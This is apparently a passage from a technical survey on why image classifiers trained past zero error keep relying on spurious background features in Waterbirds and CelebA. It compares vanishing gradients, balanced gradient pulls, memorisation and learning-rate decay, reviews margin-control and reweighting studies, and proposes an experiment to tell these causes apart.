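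They also found that, without class balancing, a new last layer trained on held-out images did no better than the original network on any of their four datasets. In controlled tests, it clearly helped only when the held-out groups were better balanced than the training groups. So the network had kept the features needed to recognise blond men, but a new last layer used them well only when it was trained on unseen images with enough weight on the minority group.

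## Experiments that separate vanishing gradients from other causes

A network may fit all its training data and still rely on the background for at least four reasons. The loss on its minority examples may have saturated, leaving their gradients too small to remove the spurious weight. The gradients from majority and minority examples may have cancelled. The network may have memorised its minority images. Or the training schedule may have lowered the learning rate so close to zero that the weights barely change, whatever their gradients. The table lists the results expected under each cause well after training error reaches zero.

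| Cause | Minority training loss | Gradient along the spurious direction | Spurious share | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradients | Near zero | Tiny and downward, with the minority pull clearly larger than the majority pull | Almost constant | Flat |
| Balanced pulls | Near zero, but on average about 19 times the majority's at p = 0.95 | Near zero, because two much larger pulls cancel | Falls slowly as the core weight grows | Rises slowly |
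| Memorised minority | Near zero in training, high on new minority examples | Small and upward | Settles at a high value | Low, and flat or falling |
| Learning rate decayed to zero | Stops falling at any level | Any size, in either direction | Constant | Flat |

Worst-group accuracy is the weakest evidence of the four. Its curve can look flat under every cause, because noise from a small test group easily hides a slow rise. The gradient is the most informative, but only if we measure the majority and minority contributions separately. A net gradient of 0.00001 could mean that two opposing contributions of about 0.0005 nearly cancel, or that both contributions have nearly vanished.

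### Learning-rate decay

Many training schedules lower the learning rate along half a cosine wave, so it is close to zero in the last epochs. The CelebA runs in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) used such a schedule. We calculate that under this schedule the last quarter of the epochs contributes only 2.5% of the summed learning rate, and the last tenth only 0.16%.

Progress in the two-weight model depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In a long run, the core weight grows by 0.025 in the last quarter of a cosine schedule, compared with 0.29 at a constant rate. The decaying learning rate, not saturation, causes this more than tenfold difference.

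A constant learning rate removes this problem but makes the results noisier. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used the largest fixed rate at which training was stable. Worst-group error then varied so much between epochs that they reported its average over the last ten.

### Spectral decoupling

If saturation keeps the spurious weight in place, a loss that doesn't saturate should let it move. Spectral decoupling, the remedy for gradient starvation proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, is such a loss. It adds a squared penalty on the network's outputs to cross-entropy:

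L = Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) · f(xᵢ)²]

Because the label is +1 or −1, f(x)² equals the squared margin. Each example's loss therefore falls until the margin reaches a target, then rises. By our calculation, the target is about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 3.4 for λ = 0.01. Past the target, the gradient pulls the margin back and grows with the distance from the target instead of vanishing.

On CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, averaged over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. These runs used a variant of the penalty, (λ/2)(f(x) − γ)², with λ and γ tuned separately for each class. Giving each class its own target γ can make the network more likely to predict "blond", so some of the gain may have come from correcting the class imbalance.

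Even a clean gain wouldn't be evidence of freezing, because the penalty also changes the solution that training approaches. In the two-weight model, the margins c + s and c − s can both equal the target only if the spurious weight s is zero, so the penalised loss is lowest there, whatever the correlation strength.

The change is also fast. We calculate that, with zero initial weights and λ = 0.1, the spurious share falls to 0.1 by t = 63, compared with t = 5.7 million without the penalty. Normalised gradient descent, which only removes the slowdown, leaves the spurious weight at its balance point of 1.47, so stronger gradients alone do not explain this speed.

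Pezeshki and colleagues also used coloured images of handwritten digits to examine what the penalised network had learned. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with plain training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images.

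They then removed the digits and left only the colours. Both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to predict from colour. The plain network's predictions on these images had almost complete confidence. The penalised network's had much less, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. The penalty reduced colour's influence relative to the digit's but did not eliminate it.

This experiment is a limited test of the freezing claim because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test distribution, and the penalised network reached only 70.0% training accuracy. The claim is about what happens after training error reaches zero, and this network never got that far.

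### Why cross-entropy can favour the shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain the success of spectral decoupling differently. They argue that plain training relies on the spurious feature because it approaches the max-margin classifier, which can use smaller weights by combining the spurious feature with memorised noise.

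The main example is a linear classifier with 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. One input is the core feature, which always equals the label. Another is the spurious feature, which is ten times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 are random noise.

A weight of 0.1 on the spurious input gives every majority example a margin of 1, whereas the core input would need a weight of 1. The classifier can then fit the minority examples by adding a multiple of the sum of their noise vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its label, to its weights. With d inputs, this raises the margin of each minority example roughly in proportion to d, while its effect on other examples is random and grows only with √d. When d is large enough, the classifier can therefore fit the minority through noise without changing the majority's margins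 much.

Plain training reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40%. Puli and colleagues report that test accuracy was still no better than chance after 50,000 epochs, and an appendix gives the same result for 100,000. The classifier correctly classified about 90% of new majority examples and 30% of new minority ones.

They call their alternative losses margin control. Each one falls as the margin grows up to a threshold and rises after it, so training pushes all the margins towards the same value. They tested four:

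- Spectral decoupling adds a multiple of f(x)² to the loss.
- The log penalty adds a multiple of log(1 + f(x)²), which grows more slowly for large outputs.
- σ-stitch follows cross-entropy up to a margin u and then mirrors it, treating a margin m above u as 2u − m.
- σ-damp multiplies the margin by 1 − σ(m/T) before computing the loss, where σ is the logistic function and T sets the scale. The loss is lowest at a margin of 1.278T. (The main text gives 0.278T, which is the largest value of the damped margin.)

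With the margin-control losses, the linear classifier reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs. A network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples of the same kind, also reached 100% with these losses. With plain training, its accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 epochs, when its loss was below 10⁻¹⁰.

Adding weight decay gives some evidence about whether plain training in this example has stalled in its slow phase or is still approaching a bad solution. In a version with 800 inputs, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties lowered it below the accuracy with no penalty. If the spurious weight were only a leftover that the loss no longer corrected, more weight decay should have helped remove it. The result makes more sense if the spurious solution is the one with less total weight.

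Puli and colleagues also prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature when the minority is small enough, the spurious input is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. The proof doesn't cover their experiment, which had about three noise inputs per minority example. By our calculation, the proof's constants require tens of thousands per minority example when there are 1,000 training examples. Computing the max-margin classifier directly on the experiment's data would be a simple way to check whether the result holds there.

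Their account of spectral decoupling is more convincing in this case than the one based on gradient starvation, which assumes that training examples are nearly perpendicular. Here the large spurious input makes many pairs of examples strongly aligned, yet the penalty still works.

### Margin control on images

Puli and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with Adam on Waterbirds and CelebA. They chose settings and stopping points in two ways, by worst-group validation accuracy and by class-balanced validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two seeds.

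| Loss | Waterbirds, selected with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, selected with group labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Log penalty | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% |
| σ-damp | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| σ-stitch | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

Every margin-control loss outperformed cross-entropy in every column. The CelebA comparison with group labels is the least certain, because the two cross-entropy runs had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. As in the earlier CelebA experiment, the margin-control losses had separate settings for each class, so they corrected class imbalance as well as limiting margins.

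Cross-entropy on CelebA was also very sensitive to learning rate and weight decay. Only two of eight combinations reached 60% worst-group accuracy, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% at all eight. The best cross-entropy network came from epoch 13 of a run with a large learning rate and strong weight decay. Its loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.7. In a run with a smaller learning rate, the minority had a clearly higher loss than the majority, and worst-group accuracy was about 20 points lower.

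Puli and colleagues conclude that the large learning rate and weight decay kept the margins from growing, much as margin control does. The best network was therefore far from saturated, which fits the freezing argument. But it had not memorised its minority images, and because epoch 13 was selected, the score is not evidence about later training.

Equal margins rule out reliance on the spurious feature only under some conditions. Puli and colleagues prove that they rule it out in their linear task when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, because random noise then can't contribute the same amount to every margin. With more dimensions than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some of them use the spurious feature.

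Margin control fails in the private-coordinate model. The model's max-margin classifier already gives every training example the same margin, even when it misclassifies every new minority example. Gradient descent from zero weights on a margin-control loss finds the smallest weights that give all examples the target margin, and these have the same spurious share as the max-margin classifier. Success on Waterbirds therefore suggests that the network differed from this model, or that early stopping and the class-specific settings helped.

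### Losses with a heavier tail

Another way to keep gradients from vanishing so quickly is to replace the exponential tail of cross-entropy with a polynomial one. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, did this to restore the effect of example weights late in training. For margins of at least β, their loss is

ℓ(m) = 1/(m − (β − 1))^α

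and for smaller margins it is an ordinary decreasing loss such as cross-entropy. With α = 1 and β = 1, the tail is simply 1/m. At a margin of 10, its gradient is 0.01, about 220 times the gradient of cross-entropy.

Training still drives the margins to infinity, but towards a different classifier. For linear models, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the direction that minimises

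Σᵢ wᵢ/(margin of example i)^α

among classifiers of norm 1 that fit all the data, where wᵢ is the example's weight in the loss. The max-margin classifier depends only on the examples with the smallest margins. Here every example keeps some influence, and its weight matters permanently.

Without reweighting, this makes the spurious feature more persistent in the two-weight model. Under the 1/m tail, each group's margin grows with the cube root of its size multiplied by time, so the two margins keep a fixed ratio instead of a fixed gap. At p = 0.95 the majority margin is always about 2.7 times the minority margin late in training. We calculate that the spurious share tends to

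(∛19 − 1)/(∛19 + 1) = 0.45

while under cross-entropy it tends to zero. The gradients are much larger, but the majority uses them to keep raising the spurious weight. If we give the two groups equal weight, the share tends to zero under the heavier tail too. So in this model, slower saturation is harmful by itself and helps only once the correlation in the weighted data is gone.

The neural network experiments show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 2% of CelebA, which left only 33 images of blond men. They ran SGD for 100 epochs with a constant learning rate and no regularisation, continuing past 100% training accuracy, and repeated each run with ten seeds. The table gives average accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each group.

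| Example weights | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Inverse of group size | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Inverse of group size, squared | 78.7% | 82.7% |

The loss with the heavier tail did slightly worse without reweighting and better with it. It also did worse without reweighting on a task of telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats in the training data, at 56.4% against 60.5%. If vanishing gradients were the main obstacle, making them vanish more slowly should have helped even without reweighting.

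Tuning the weights and the loss's tail raised worst-group accuracy on the CelebA subset from 43.1% to 53.3%. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size raised it to 72.1%, although the standard error was 8.6 points. Early stopping also raised the average accuracy of reweighted cross-entropy from 79.3% to 84.9%, so the network had been better earlier in the run. The network had only 33 blond men to fit, so memorisation is a likely reason for both results.

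The results of margin control and polynomial tails are therefore easier to predict from the solution each loss leads to than from how quickly its gradients shrink.

### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining tests what a new last layer can achieve with a finished network's features. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained in the ordinary way, refitted the last layer once on each of ten random group-balanced subsets of the validation images, and averaged the resulting weights. They also penalised the absolute values of the weights, which can set the weights on unhelpful features to exactly zero.

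| Dataset | Worst group, original layer | Worst group, new layer | Average, original layer | Average, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The networks had learned the core feature, but their last layers used it poorly. Izmailov and colleagues found that special training methods hardly improve the learned features. Once the last layers were refitted, networks trained with group information did at most one or two points better than networks trained the standard way.

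These results rule out a failure to learn the core feature, but refitting should work under any of the four causes in the opening table. A new layer has no frozen weights. Balanced groups remove the majority's advantage, so the pulls on the spurious weight cancel when it is near zero. Details memorised from training images don't help to fit validation images. We can't tell from the improvement which of these changes mattered.

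A further test could put the refitted layer back into the network and resume ordinary training. The spurious weight should stay near its new low value if gradients have practically vanished, but climb back if the pull of the majority examples was maintaining the old weight or the network had memorised the minority examples. In the two-weight model, we set the spurious weight to zero at t = 1,000 and continued training. By t = 2,000 it had returned to 0.73, half its former value.

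The new layer's outputs would have to be scaled to keep training loss the same as before the change. A layer with smaller outputs would have smaller margins and larger gradients, so the spurious weight could return even if it had been frozen. The training set would also have to keep its original group proportions.

### Blurring images after convergence

In the memorisation account, a network's predictions for majority and minority images differ even when the losses on both are close to zero. To test this, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a pretrained ResNet-50 to convergence on Waterbirds. He then applied the same Gaussian blur to every training image, with a kernel of 21 pixels (about a tenth of the image's width), and recorded whether the predicted class changed.

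| Group | Training images | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 minority images. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network from its initial weights, sampling the four groups equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. Average test accuracy also rose, from 85.8% to 88.9%.

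Kumar concludes that the network fits majority images with a shared rule but memorises minority images individually, which makes its predictions on the minority images fragile. The flip rates fit this explanation, but they could also arise without memorisation, because blur removes the fine detail of a bird while leaving most of the colour and layout of a forest or lake. This weakens the core feature more than the spurious one.

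Suppose the bird contributes 6 to an image's margin and the background 2.94. If blur lowers the bird's contribution to 2 and leaves the background's unchanged, the majority margin falls from 8.94 to 4.94, and the minority margin falls from 3.06 to −0.94. Only the minority prediction changes, even though the network hasn't memorised anything.

Blurring new minority images that the network classifies correctly could separate the two explanations, because the network can't have memorised those images. If blurring changes the predictions for these images about as often as for training images with similar margins, the background is enough to explain the changes. A much higher rate of change among the training images would support memorisation. Blurring the bird and the background separately would also help distinguish the explanations.

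The results come from one dataset and one seed, and Kumar didn't test other blur sizes. He mentions preliminary evidence that the difference between the groups is weaker earlier in training, but gives no figures. Measuring the flip rates at many checkpoints would be especially useful, because memorisation should make predictions for minority images more fragile at about the time the network fits them.

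### A protocol for testing the freezing claim

Waterbirds is the best place to test the claim directly, because its images are composites. We can place the same test bird on land and on water and compare the two margins. Half the difference is the background's contribution, s, and the average is the bird's contribution, c. This measures the spurious weight's effect on the output and the spurious share without depending on worst-group accuracy. A suitable run would have five parts:

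1. Train a pretrained network with SGD at a constant learning rate, without weight decay or reweighting. Correct the wrong labels first, since a few mislabelled images can sustain spurious weight.
2. Record the loss and margins of each of the four groups, on both training and test images, along with s and c.
3. Measure how strongly each training group pulls on s. If ∇s is the gradient of the background's contribution with respect to the network's weights, and ∇L_g is the gradient of group g's part of the training loss, the pull is −∇s · ∇L_g. A positive value means that the group is raising s.
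4. Continue far past zero training error, saving the network each time the number of steps doubles. The two-weight model changes with the logarithm of time, so evenly spaced checkpoints would make a moving share look constant.
5. Copy the network at several of these checkpoints and continue each copy in two ways, with ordinary steps and with gradients divided by the average training loss.

An experiment that divides each gradient step by the loss should use a running average of the loss over the whole training set. With batches of 32, about 19% of Waterbirds batches contain no minority image. These batches usually have a very low loss, so dividing by the batch's own loss would greatly enlarge steps that raise the spurious weight. The experiment would then change the balance between the groups as well as the speed of training.

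The rescaled copy separates the causes because s and c should change differently under each. If vanishing gradients were preventing or slowing the removal of spurious weight, s should fall. If the pulls were balanced, s should stay constant while c grows. If training is heading for a memorising solution, both s and c should grow, and the margins of new minority images should stay low or fall. For a finished run with a decayed learning rate, resuming training at a constant rate is enough to show whether the schedule had stopped it.

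More than one cause can apply, and we can work out how much each contributes from the size of the change in s. In the two-weight model that starts with a spurious weight of 2.94, the weight falls to 1.82 by t = 100. Rescaled steps would lower it to 1.47 and no further. Vanishing gradients would account for 0.35 of the remaining weight and balanced pulls for the other 1.47.

Researchers have already run several parts of this experiment separately. Sagawa and colleagues ran plain training on Waterbirds for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate, and Wang and colleagues continued their CelebA runs past 100% training accuracy. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) tracked accuracy separately for training examples with and without the spurious correlation, including on Waterbirds. Its main finding is that networks kept close to a linear approximation were less prone to learn the spurious feature at the start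 of training. Puli and colleagues plotted training loss for the majority and minority groups on CelebA. Nacson and colleagues tested rescaled gradients, but on image tasks without a planted spurious feature.

We know of no published run that measures the majority and minority groups' separate contributions to the gradient on the spurious-feature weights after zero training error. We also know of none that continues training the same Waterbirds network twice, once with ordinary steps and once with rescaled steps.
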